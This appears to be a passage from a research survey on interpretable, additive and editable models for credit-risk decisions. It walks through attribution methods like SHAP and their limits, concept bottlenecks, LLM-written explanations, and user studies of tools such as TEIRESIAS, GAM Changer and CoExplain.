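A total of −0.8 corresponds to a default probability of $1/(1+e^{0.8})$, or 31%. Suppose the manager discovers that the debt belongs to another firm with a similar name. Removing the debt part lowers the total to −1.4 and the probability to 20%, and nothing else in the table has to change.

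Even in this simple case, the parts add up only in log-odds. Removing the debt part took 11 percentage points off the joinery's risk, but adding it to the baseline would raise the risk by only 8 points, from 12% to 20%. For a customer with a 1.8% risk, the same part adds 1.4 points. In each case, it multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8. A screen that reports "debt: +11 points" is easier to read than the table, but the manager could not apply that figure to the next customer.

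### When one part depends on another

Now suppose that debt is much less dangerous for customers with steady orders. The modeller adds a pairwise term worth −0.5 for customers who have both. The joinery does, so its total becomes −1.3 and its risk 21%. With the joinery's payment history, the four possible totals are:

| | Unsteady orders | Steady orders |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| High debt | −0.5 | −1.3 |

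The debt part is still +0.6. A manager who crosses out only that part gets a total of −1.9, or 13%. But the −0.5 also does not apply to a customer with low debt, so the correct total is −1.4, or 20%. Debt therefore changes the joinery's total by only 0.1, while steady orders, listed at −0.3, change it by 0.8.

Another problem is that +0.6 is not the only valid number for debt. The modeller could write the same model with a debt part of +0.1 for everyone and an extra +0.5 for customers with high debt *and* unsteady orders. All four totals would be the same in both versions, so comparing their accuracy could not show which to prefer. Software can pick one version by convention, for example by making each pairwise map average out to zero, but the number for debt then depends on the convention.

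The manager can still read debt and stability together in the small table above. This is manageable for one pair, but 23 inputs have 253 possible pairs, and a model that needed many of them would not really be additive.

Parts also mislead when inputs are strongly correlated. If heavy debt and late payment nearly always occur together, a model with +0.9 for late payment and +0.6 for debt makes almost the same predictions on past cases as one with +1.5 for late payment and nothing for debt. Someone reading the second model would conclude that debt is harmless, and would discover the mistake only when a customer borrowed heavily but paid on time.

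### Grouping inputs into subscales

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues built a two-layer model that keeps related inputs together. They used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, released by the American credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 inputs each.

The first layer sorts the inputs into ten subscales of one to four inputs each. Three inputs about the length of a person's credit history, for instance, form a subscale called "Trade Open Time". Within a subscale $k$, each input earns points from a stepped curve, and the sum becomes a default probability based on those inputs alone:

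$$r^{[k]} = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in k} f_p(x_p)\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts it in the same way:

$$r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, r^{[k]}\Big)$$

The curves are simple enough to write out. An outside risk rating below 64 adds 1.799 points, and the points fall in steps to −1.094 for a rating of 81 or more. Chen and colleagues also constrained such curves to match lenders' expectations, so a better rating can never raise the estimated risk. In one demonstration case, the model estimates a 95.2% risk of default. The two largest contributions come from the subscales for missed payments (1.973) and length of credit history (1.947).

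In the formulas, the ten subscales add up in log-odds, so a loan officer can read one without the others. Inputs within a subscale don't add up this way, because the subscale's probability flattens out as it nears 100%. For example, another missed payment adds little once the subscale's risk is already high. The unit to check and dispute is therefore the subscale, or the whole curve inside it.

One of the ten consists entirely of the outside risk rating, which summarizes many risk markers. An officer can see exactly how many points the rating contributes but not what went into it, which limits how transparent the model can be.

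### Predicting named concepts first

A lender may also want to use material that does not come in columns, such as bank statements, emails and site photographs. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh, Been Kim and others introduced in 2020, puts a layer of named concepts between such material and the outcome. In one of their examples, a network checks a knee X-ray for features such as bone spurs, then grades the arthritis from those features alone.

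For the joinery, a network might read the file and score the business on three concepts: "habitually late", "depends on one large client" and "steady order book". A second, simple model would predict default from these three scores. If the network's estimates don't reflect that the joinery's large client went bust and two new ones replaced it, the manager can set "depends on one large client" to zero and get a new prediction. Building such a model is laborious because people have to label past cases with the concepts to train the network. The network that estimates the concepts also remains a black box.

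The correction works properly only if the concept's value carries no hidden extra information. Researchers call this problem leakage. Concepts usually pass to the second model as probabilities, which can encode information beyond the concept itself. Suppose the network gives "steady order book" a value of 0.81 for firms in one district and 0.84 for equally steady firms in another. The manager reads both as "probably steady", but the second model can learn that firms at 0.81 default more often, and so use the district even though it isn't one of the concepts. When the manager overwrites the value with 1, this also removes the hidden signal, and the prediction changes for a reason that nobody can see.

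When the named concepts leave out useful information, training a network end to end encourages leakage, because hiding that information in the concept estimates improves accuracy. Training the two stages separately reduces this effect, and rounding the concepts to yes or no removes most of the room for a hidden signal. Both measures can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. A lender can test for leakage by replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones for past customers. If the predictions get worse, the second model was relying on something other than the concepts.

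### Dividing up a black box

Many models in use have no readable parts, so an analyst has to divide their output afterwards. The usual way to do this comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. A method called SHAP applies this rule to predictions, treating the inputs as players. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

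For the joinery's model without the pairwise term, with a reference customer at the baseline, Shapley's rule gives exactly the parts in the first table. With the pairwise term, debt changes the log-odds by +0.6 if it comes before stability and by +0.1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is +0.35. Stability gets −0.55 and payment history keeps its +0.9. The values add up to the right total of −1.3, as Shapley's rule guarantees. But 0.35 is an average of two situations, and changing debt would not change the log-odds by that amount for any customer with this payment history.

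Treating debt and stability as one player fixes this. The pair then contributes −0.2 in every order because it does not interact with payment history. The manager learns less about debt on its own but can trust the number for the pair. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives this idea some mathematical support. It proves that standard attributions, which give each input a separate number, fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups, though someone still has to find the right groups.

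Few models accept "debt unknown" as an input, so KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, fills the gap with values from other customers' records, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains. This can create customers who could not exist, such as a two-year-old firm with ten years of payment records. The model's outputs for these customers are guesses, but they count towards the explanation. These guesses also make deception possible, and the same paper cites work in which a biased model looked harmless under SHAP.

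### Several models and a rule

The wholesaler's rule uses the output of one model, but a rule can also use several. *Explainable AI for business decision-making* (Lopardo, 2021) describes a phone company that uses one model to predict whether a customer will leave and another to predict the revenue from keeping them. A rule then combines the two predictions with facts such as age to decide who gets an offer. The rule is already readable, so there is little reason to treat the whole system as a black box.

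SMACE, the method of Lopardo and colleagues, explains the rule and the models separately and then joins the results. Each condition in the rule gets a number $r$ between −1 and 1. It is positive if the case meets the condition and negative if not, and it is larger the closer the case lies to the cutoff. An attribution method, KernelSHAP by default, gives each input $j$ a share $\hat{\phi}_j^{(m)}$ of each model $m$. The total for an input is

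$$e_j = r_j + \sum_m r_m\,\hat{\phi}_j^{(m)}$$

In this example, the wholesaler ships without review if the default risk is at most 25% and the order is at most $50,000. Risks range from 0 to 100% and orders from $0 to $100,000. The joinery's $40,000 order is below its limit by 0.1 of the range, so SMACE scores it +0.9. The joinery's risk, 31% in the version without the pairwise term, exceeds its limit by 0.06 of the range, so SMACE scores it −0.94. SMACE then divides the −0.94 in proportion to the size of the model's parts, giving −0.47 to payment history, −0.31 to debt and −0.16 to stability.

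The last number is misleading because the formula drops the sign of each part. Steady orders *lowered* the joinery's risk, yet they appear as a reason for holding the order. A manager would do better to read the two layers in turn, first seeing that the order failed the risk condition by six points, then which parts raised or lowered the risk.

Lopardo and colleagues tested SMACE on an artificial case that missed one condition narrowly and another by a wide margin. SMACE ranked the narrow miss higher, while SHAP and LIME (a method that makes small random changes to a case and fits a weighted sum to the model's responses) scored the two equally. But the researchers had decided beforehand that narrow misses should rank higher, so the result partly reflects their definition. In a more neutral test, they changed the inputs each method identified as responsible and checked how often the decision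 flipped. SMACE did clearly better in a cancer-treatment example, matched SHAP in fraud detection, and had no clear lead in phone offers.

It also assumes that every condition compares one number with a fixed cutoff. The wholesaler's actual rule compares the size of an order with a credit line that depends on the score, so it would have to be rewritten to fit.

### What an attribution leaves open

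The joinery's debt can matter even if its SHAP value is zero. In a model whose only input is debt, the SHAP value is the customer's predicted risk minus the average prediction. A customer whose predicted risk equals the average therefore gets a zero, however steeply the risk would climb if they borrowed a little more.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this observation to methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

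Suppose a manager wants to know whether more debt would raise or lower the estimated risk, and has some procedure for inferring this from the attributions. Let sensitivity be the rate at which it correctly detects "raises" in the worst case, and specificity the same for "lowers". The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a procedure is guaranteed to detect "raises" 80% of the time, its guarantee for "lowers" can therefore be no higher than 20%. A coin weighted to land on "raises" 80% of the time would do as well. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the customer but differ far away in a way that makes their attributions the same.

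This is a worst-case result, and it holds only for sufficiently flexible models, which include most neural networks. It does not apply to linear models. Additive models with visible curves avoid the problem in another way, because the manager can see the slope of the debt curve instead of inferring it from a single number.

Real networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying whether raising an input would raise the output, and at finding inputs that had little effect on the output. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but not on images. The researchers advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly many times. For example, a manager who wants to know the effect of more debt can enter a higher debt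 and look at the result.

Attribution methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often encountered such conflicts. One data scientist described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

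Recent work on credit data finds the same problem in milder form:

- Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model of consumer loans. The two shared eight of their ten most important inputs but agreed only weakly on the order. With 17 inputs in all, two random lists of ten would share about six.
- In *XALIGN* (2026), three methods agreed about loan duration and the amount of credit. For age, two of them found that several middle and older groups lowered the prediction, while the third found almost no effect.
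- *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both SHAP and LIME as highly unstable for a neural network on bank and home-equity data, and left them out of its main analysis.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the prediction responds to small changes, and SHAP measures the distance from an average. A credit manager who sees only "debt: +0.35" can't tell which of these the number represents.

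### Can a strange part show that a decision is wrong?

Suppose the explanation is faithful and the manager knows the business. The manager finds that, for figures close to the joinery's, a larger order *lowers* the estimated risk, which makes no sense. Is this a reason to release the order?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a clash between an explanation and a sound intuition is weak evidence that the decision is wrong. The intuition might be that similar customers should get similar decisions, that a higher income should help, or that a certain fact should be enough for approval. The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, such a clash reveals an error somewhere near the case, but they also give counterexamples in which the decision on the case itself is correct. Most models have an error somewhere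 near most customers, so finding one is little reason to think a particular customer's decision is wrong.

The proofs cover LIME, counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that would flip the decision) and Anchors (a set of conditions that almost guarantees the decision). A variant of Shapley values is expected to do even worse, because it depends on predictions for cases very different from the customer's.

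This limit would remain even with a better explanation. An additive model's curve can show exactly how the model uses an input and contain an absurd dip, yet the joinery may still be a bad risk. The dip is a good reason to repair the model, because somebody near it will get a wrong estimate. Parts that look wrong are therefore better evidence for steering the model than for overriding a particular decision.

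Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence for overturning a single decision. One is a wrong input, such as the other firm's debt in the joinery's file, if correcting it changes the decision. Another is a relevant fact that the model didn't use, such as the bankruptcy of the joinery's client. In both cases, a modular explanation can show people where to look, but the evidence comes from outside the model.

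The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 35 would approve the joinery while 65 would refuse it. Whatever the right decision is on the available data, at least 35 of the models are wrong. If the lender picked its model from the 100 at random, there was at least a 35% chance of a wrong decision, and an explanation of the chosen model alone would not reveal this.

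### What readable models cost in accuracy

On the FICO data, Chen and colleagues found no loss in predictive performance, which they measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. "Ranges" means that the researchers first cut the inputs into ranges, as described above. XGBoost is a popular method that adds up many small decision trees.

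| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | Ranges | 0.806 |
| One-layer additive model | Ranges | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | Ranges | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | Ranges | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | Original | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | Original | 0.771 |

The differences among the top four are far smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about 0.025. Cutting the inputs into ranges, which lets a weighted sum follow a curve, raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.03. On these data, a simple weighted sum fell short mainly because it couldn't follow curves, which people can read, rather than because it left out interactions, which people mostly can't read. The result may overstate how well simple models perform, because one of the inputs was a ready-made risk rating.

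In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026), XGBoost correctly predicted 87.5% of American lenders' decisions to approve or refuse mortgages, while logistic regression predicted only 75.2%. Since the lenders approved about 75% of applications, logistic regression was hardly better than predicting "approve" every time. This shows that a plain weighted sum can perform badly, but the comparison did not include an additive model with curves.

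Making a model more complex may improve it very little. Pratama and Tseng combined five models into one with an AUC of 0.954, significantly better than the best single model. At the cutoff they used, the combined model caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%.

These figures suggest that a readable model loses little accuracy where curves are enough and more where interactions matter. Interactions also prevent people from reading the parts separately, so a firm that needs them for accuracy loses some modularity whichever model it chooses. The wholesaler could measure the loss of accuracy by training an additive model and a black box on the same records and comparing the orders each gets wrong.

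Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to fully readable models than accuracy. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper on the two-layer model, acknowledges that companies do not usually want a fully readable model, because they may prefer to keep their formula secret.

### Explanations written by language models

Few customers want a decision explained as a table of log-odds. Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model to predict mortgage decisions and explain them in prose. The model first produces private reasoning, then an explanation, and then the decision. The first round of training rewarded correct decisions, and the second rewarded polite, readable letters to applicants.

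Three mortgage professionals each compared the trained model's notes with the untrained model's on ten applications, and preferred the trained model's in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Members of the public preferred its letters in 418 of 536. These ratings do not show that the explanations were faithful, and the training never rewarded faithfulness directly. The trained model also made better decisions than the untrained one, which may account for some of the preference.

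The designers wanted the model to use the same decision rule for both kinds of text. But its published error rates imply that it approved roughly 74% of applications when it wrote for professionals and 87% when it wrote for applicants. In at least one case in eight, then, the model would have given one decision in the professional's note and a different one in the applicant's letter.

In the additive model, the manager can remove the debt term and work out the new risk. The sentences of a prose explanation are not parts in this sense, even when the explanation is written before the decision. If the manager deletes a sentence about debt, they still can't tell how much the decision depended on it. They could run the model again without the sentence, but the new answer would come from the same network, which they can't read.

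Pratama and Tseng tried a more cautious design, in which a language model only had to describe numbers from SHAP and LIME. They gave it the four most important inputs with their directions and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they audited, it described three of the four as raising the risk when the numbers showed them lowering it. This is one case with a small, old model, and a newer one might copy the directions correctly. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking every generated statement against the attributions before anyone reads it. That would catch such reversals, but not errors in the attributions themselves.

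## Experiments in which people read and change a model's parts

If part of a model looks absurd, the credit manager has good reason to repair it. But they can do so only if they can find the faulty part, understand it and change it without breaking something else. Researchers first tried to give experts this ability in medicine, half a century ago.

### Correcting MYCIN one rule at a time

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let an expert trace a wrong conclusion back to the rules that produced it and correct them.

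In Davis's worked example, MYCIN attributes a patient's blood infection to E. coli and Pseudomonas. The expert rejects Pseudomonas and names two other bacteria that MYCIN has missed. The repair then goes as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to Pseudomonas. The rule applied partly because MYCIN had not established which family the organism belonged to.
2. The expert accepts the rule, but replies that MYCIN should have established the family, and names it.
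3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have done so, marking the condition on which each failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with either, so a rule must be missing.
4. The expert types a new rule in English and corrects the program's first, garbled version of it. TEIRESIAS points out that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body, and the expert adds that condition.
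5. TEIRESIAS reruns the case. The new rule establishes the family, which blocks the Pseudomonas rule and lets another rule identify the two missing bacteria.

This was possible because MYCIN kept its medical rules apart from the program that applied them, so the expert could discuss medicine without touching any code. The rules also didn't call one another directly. Each applied whenever the known facts met its conditions, so the expert could add one without rewriting the rest.

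The example demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, because Davis created the fault by deleting one of MYCIN's existing rules, and the expert named in the program's log is "Dr. Davis". Davis also thought adding one rule at a time suited nearly finished systems, and he had only briefly considered how to check a new rule's effect on all the others.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, calls the team's attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers (specialists who turned doctors' knowledge into rules) "largely unsuccessful". Tools like TEIRESIAS would probably be enough for very simple subjects, but experts seemed to have less time for more complex ones. The team's best way to keep the rules consistent was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of them. The team never tested MYCIN on hospital wards.

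*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from 1986, distinguishes two kinds of modularity that people often confuse. Rules are *syntactically* modular if someone can add or delete one without rewriting the others. They are *semantically* modular if each rule also stays correct whatever the other rules establish. A rule that parallel lines never meet is modular in both senses. Rules about what is likely are usually modular only in the syntactic sense.

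In their example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. This suggests a burglary, until the car radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The rule "if the alarm rings, suspect a burglary" therefore has no single correct strength. Similarly, a rule that late payment signals risk should count for less once another rule accounts for the joinery's bankrupt client. Whoever adds the new rule should revisit the old one, but the software will still run if they don't.

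### Which parts are easiest to read

The rules in MYCIN could be read in any order. Many later models are ordered lists: "if the customer is new, refuse; otherwise, if the order is under $5,000, ship; otherwise…" *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) explains that each rule in such a list depends on all the rules above it. To explain why the ninth rule applied, for example, a reader has to work out why none of the first eight did.

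*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) tested sets of independent rules as an alternative to ordered lists. People answered questions about the sets, and described in writing what the sets predicted, faster and more accurately than they did with ordered lists. The training method also favoured rules that were few, short and rarely overlapping, so independence may not explain the whole difference. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports a similar effect among 46 graduate students who knew machine learning and worked with either a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) or an ordered list. On one question, 91% answered correctly with the tree.

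In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues studied what makes a set of rules hard to use by varying the number of lines, the repetition of terms and the number of newly defined concepts. They used made-up tasks so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. New concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did. A lender who defines "habitually late" once and uses it in six rules makes the page tidier, but readers may take longer to apply the rules.

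People also seem able to use only a limited number of parts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied explanations that describe an image model's output through named concepts. Some methods use hundreds of concepts, but in their human studies explanations became much less useful beyond about 32. The FICO credit model's ten subscales are well within that limit, if it also applies to credit models.

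People can read a rule without knowing why it is there. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diagnoses but left out the knowledge of disease that justified the links, and that adding this knowledge would make the system easier to understand and modify. The MYCIN team found that rules good enough for diagnosis were not good enough for teaching students, contrary to what they had assumed. Old rules sometimes astonished even the project's own experts, so TEIRESIAS prompted users for a written reason with every change.

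### Editing a curve

The pneumonia model described earlier wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. In an additive model, someone can easily fix this by setting the asthma term to zero and leaving the other terms as they are. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from other inputs that tend to accompany asthma.

GAM Changer is a tool that lets people make such repairs without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), a team of computer scientists and physicians, present it in *Interpretability, Then What?*. The tool shows one curve at a time. Users can select part of the curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible. The tool then shows how the edit affects accuracy, for all patients or a chosen group, and which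 patients it affects. It also records each edit so that users can explain or undo it.

The team used it to repair the model's curve for age and to remove the asthma effect. The curve showed the risk of death jumping by 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87, then dropping past 100 to the level of people about 30 years younger. The team replaced the jump with a gradual rise and kept the oldest patients' risk level with slightly younger patients'. The edit for the oldest patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients, who were disproportionately women, and the model misclassified two more of them than before.

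Accuracy on past cases cannot show whether such an edit is right. Removing the asthma effect may slightly lower a model's accuracy on the old records even though the model would be safer to use, but a mildly bad edit might lower it by just as much.

Edits also involve value judgements. One of the physicians edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some children had implausibly low blood pressure readings, most of which were probably measurement errors. The physician kept the predicted risk high for these children because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that prostate cancer screening would call for the opposite preference, because false alarms are the greater danger there.

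These examples show what a physician can do with researchers on the same video call. In the pneumonia case, a machine learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with the physician. The team did not measure whether the edited models led to better care.

The researchers watched seven data scientists use the tool on a model of loan repayment. The participants gave it top marks for enjoyment, though they had volunteered through the online forum of a software library for such models. They disagreed about a curve on which applicants with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than applicants with a little more. Five thought this made sense because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five still raised the low-debt end of the curve. One argued that other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other did not want to "punish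 people with no debt". Another participant left that end unchanged, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

Several people read the same curve in the same way but disagreed about what to do with it. One of them worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits. But cruder editing is already common. Participants described dropping inputs or retraining until a curve looked right, in some cases because American lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused.

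### Telling a model what to ignore

A neural network has no curve to edit, but a person can still object to the inputs it uses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn the objection into a penalty during training. In simplified form, the network minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j \left( A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial x_{ij}} \right)^2$$

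Here, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if someone has marked input $j$ as irrelevant to case $i$, and 0 otherwise. The fraction measures how much the output $\hat{y}_i$ would change if that input changed slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the credit manager marks the postcode as irrelevant, the penalty grows with the network's sensitivity to it.

In one test, the researchers added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the correct digit during training but not afterwards. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch and then did badly, while a network penalised for using the patch learned to read the digits. The researchers marked the patches themselves, so the test shows that the penalty works when the marks are right, but not that people would make the right marks. Even with correct marks, a lender's network that may not use the postcode might use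 the delivery route instead.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The program showed the words behind each decision, with a bar for each word's importance. Users could drag the bars, add or remove words, and see the results at once. Among 77 participants, those who used this program scored 52% higher on understanding than those who used a conventional version, and could correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

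The task suited the method unusually well because the model treated each word separately, and most people can tell whether "goalie" belongs to hockey. Far fewer people could judge whether late payments should add 0.9 to the log-odds of default.

Concept bottleneck models allow a different kind of correction. They first estimate named concepts and then predict from those alone, so a person can correct the concepts. The researchers who introduced these models in 2020 found that replacing the network's estimates with the true values improved its grading of arthritis. But those values came from the labelled dataset, so the test assumed that the person making corrections is always right. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins and colleagues, 2023) collected people's judgements about features of birds in photographs and let them say how sure they were. Existing models handled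 unsure corrections poorly, though training them on uncertain labels could help. Similarly, a credit manager who is 70% sure that the joinery depends on one large client cannot record that doubt in a box that accepts only yes or no.

Correcting a concept is also closer to overriding a single decision than to steering the model, because the network will make the same mistake about the next customer unless someone retrains it with the correction.

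### Rewriting the rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, which lets people rewrite a model's reasoning as a whole. The user sees a flowchart of rules such as "if education is above 13 and working hours are above 36, high income", and can add, move or delete the tests in it. The software then turns the flowchart into an equivalent neural network. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no", and later layers combine the answers.

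Turning the rules into a network allows the software to improve them by training on data. Users can ask for adjustments to the cutoffs alone, or let the software reorganise the flowchart. In reorganising it, the software minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}$$

The first term is the error on the training data. The second grows as the new rules' predictions differ more from those of the user's rules, and the third grows as the flowchart changes shape. The user sets the weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders to control how much the predictions and the flowchart's shape can change. The software then extracts a new flowchart from the retrained network for the user to accept, reject or edit.

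In the experiment, 43 university students worked on three tasks with four or five inputs each: predicting whether a person had a high income, whether a house was expensive, and whether a patient was at high risk of heart disease. Fifteen students could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with the software's help. All of them first received guideline rules as background knowledge. In each task, they then predicted the model's output for 20 cases, first without its rules on the screen and then with them.

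| | Read only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output predicted correctly, rules hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Model's output predicted correctly, rules visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy on the data it was trained for | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final rules from the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
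| Editing time per task | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

(The first two rows are simple averages over the three tasks.)

Students who could edit the rules were much better at predicting what the model would do, and their rules ended up closer to the guidelines. But manual editing lowered the model's accuracy by 19 percentage points on the data it was trained for, and software assistance recovered only about half of that loss. On the guideline data, the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant, although it looks large.

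Chen and colleagues deliberately created the mismatch behind these accuracy figures. They split each dataset in two, by sex for income and heart disease and by building age for house prices. They then drew the guidelines from one half and trained the model on the other. They wanted to imitate someone with textbook knowledge who encounters a model trained on real cases that the textbook does not fit.

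The experiment's design determined much of the result. The read-only model had learned from one population, and nobody could change it, so it was bound to do relatively well on that population and badly on the other. Students in the editing groups started from guidelines that fitted the other population, so each edit that followed them was likely to move the model away from the data it had learned from. The drop to 59.8% and the 71.4% both show that people who can edit a model will transfer their beliefs into it, not that experts damage or improve models. Whether this helps depends on whether their beliefs fit the cases the model will be used on.

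The gain in understanding also has a simpler explanation, which is that students in the editing groups were often predicting the output of rules they had written themselves. "I know the rule well because I created it," one said. The read-only group had to predict the output of rules that conflicted with the guidelines they had just studied. Students also may not have been assigned to groups entirely at random, because the manual editors appear to be the same 14 people who took part in an earlier design study.

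Many participants cared more about whether rules made sense to them than about accuracy. One student in the design study worried that focusing on accuracy would lead to "illogical choices". But some gave this less weight when software suggested edits. Students accepted about 90% of the suggestions, and one, whose preferred input the software kept dropping, decided to "just follow the AI and see". Some of the suggestions were surely good, but the study can't distinguish sensible acceptance from over-reliance.

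Rewriting rules looked more efficient than labelling cases one by one. In a simulation of the heart disease task, an ordinary network needed guideline labels for 148 of the 460 cases to match the assisted students' results. Chen and colleagues estimate that labelling those cases would take a person about 16 minutes.

### When feedback backfires

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) let people choose which words a model should use to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On average, their changes did not improve the model, and they could make it worse on new reviews. People fixed the mistake in front of them without seeing how the fix affected other reviews. The credit manager could easily do the same by rewriting a rule about late payment to suit the joinery and thereby approving forty firms that are simply short of money.

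Giving feedback can also change how people see the model. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which some participants corrected the mistakes of a system that detected faces in photographs. Afterwards, they trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who had only watched, even when its accuracy had improved. This need not be bad for oversight, since someone who has corrected a model has looked closely at its errors. But a firm that asks its staff for corrections to increase their trust in a model may reduce it instead.

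*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner et al., 2020) found that people were frustrated when they saw explanations of a poor model but had no way to respond. Participants also expected the model to correct itself over time, whether or not they had given it feedback. An overseer with that expectation might notice an error but do nothing, assuming it will be fixed.

### From students to experts, and from five inputs to hundreds

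Most participants in these experiments were students or other laypeople, and most models were tiny. With groups of 14 or 15, a study can reliably detect only large effects, but CoExplain's effects on prediction were large. It is reasonable to conclude that people without technical training can read a small flowchart, change it and predict the consequences. The study provides much less evidence on whether experts' changes would be good, because the students mostly had no expertise to contribute and the experiment had to supply it as guidelines.

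Real experts could do better because they know which patterns in the data are misleading. They could also do worse if they are confident about things that are no longer true, or if they disagree as the seven data scientists did. Only an experiment with lenders, using the kind of loans they make and known outcomes, could show which is more common.

Size is a bigger obstacle. CoExplain's flowcharts had at most four levels and 16 endpoints, whereas a flowchart with ten levels can have 1,024. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting large models into sub-models that people could edit separately. They built one such model for heart tracings, whose nine modules follow the nine steps in a medical textbook. It was 92% accurate, but nobody has tested whether cardiologists can edit it. MYCIN remains the best precedent for a large system in separate parts, but its experts still needed help from engineers.

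### Control without editing the model

A firm can also give people influence without letting them change the model. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop in which one participant observed that front-line staff who cannot override a prediction grow sceptical of the model's usefulness. An experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) supports this. Participants were paid to forecast students' test scores accurately, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Most relied on their own forecasts when they could not adjust the model's, but far more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even by a few points.

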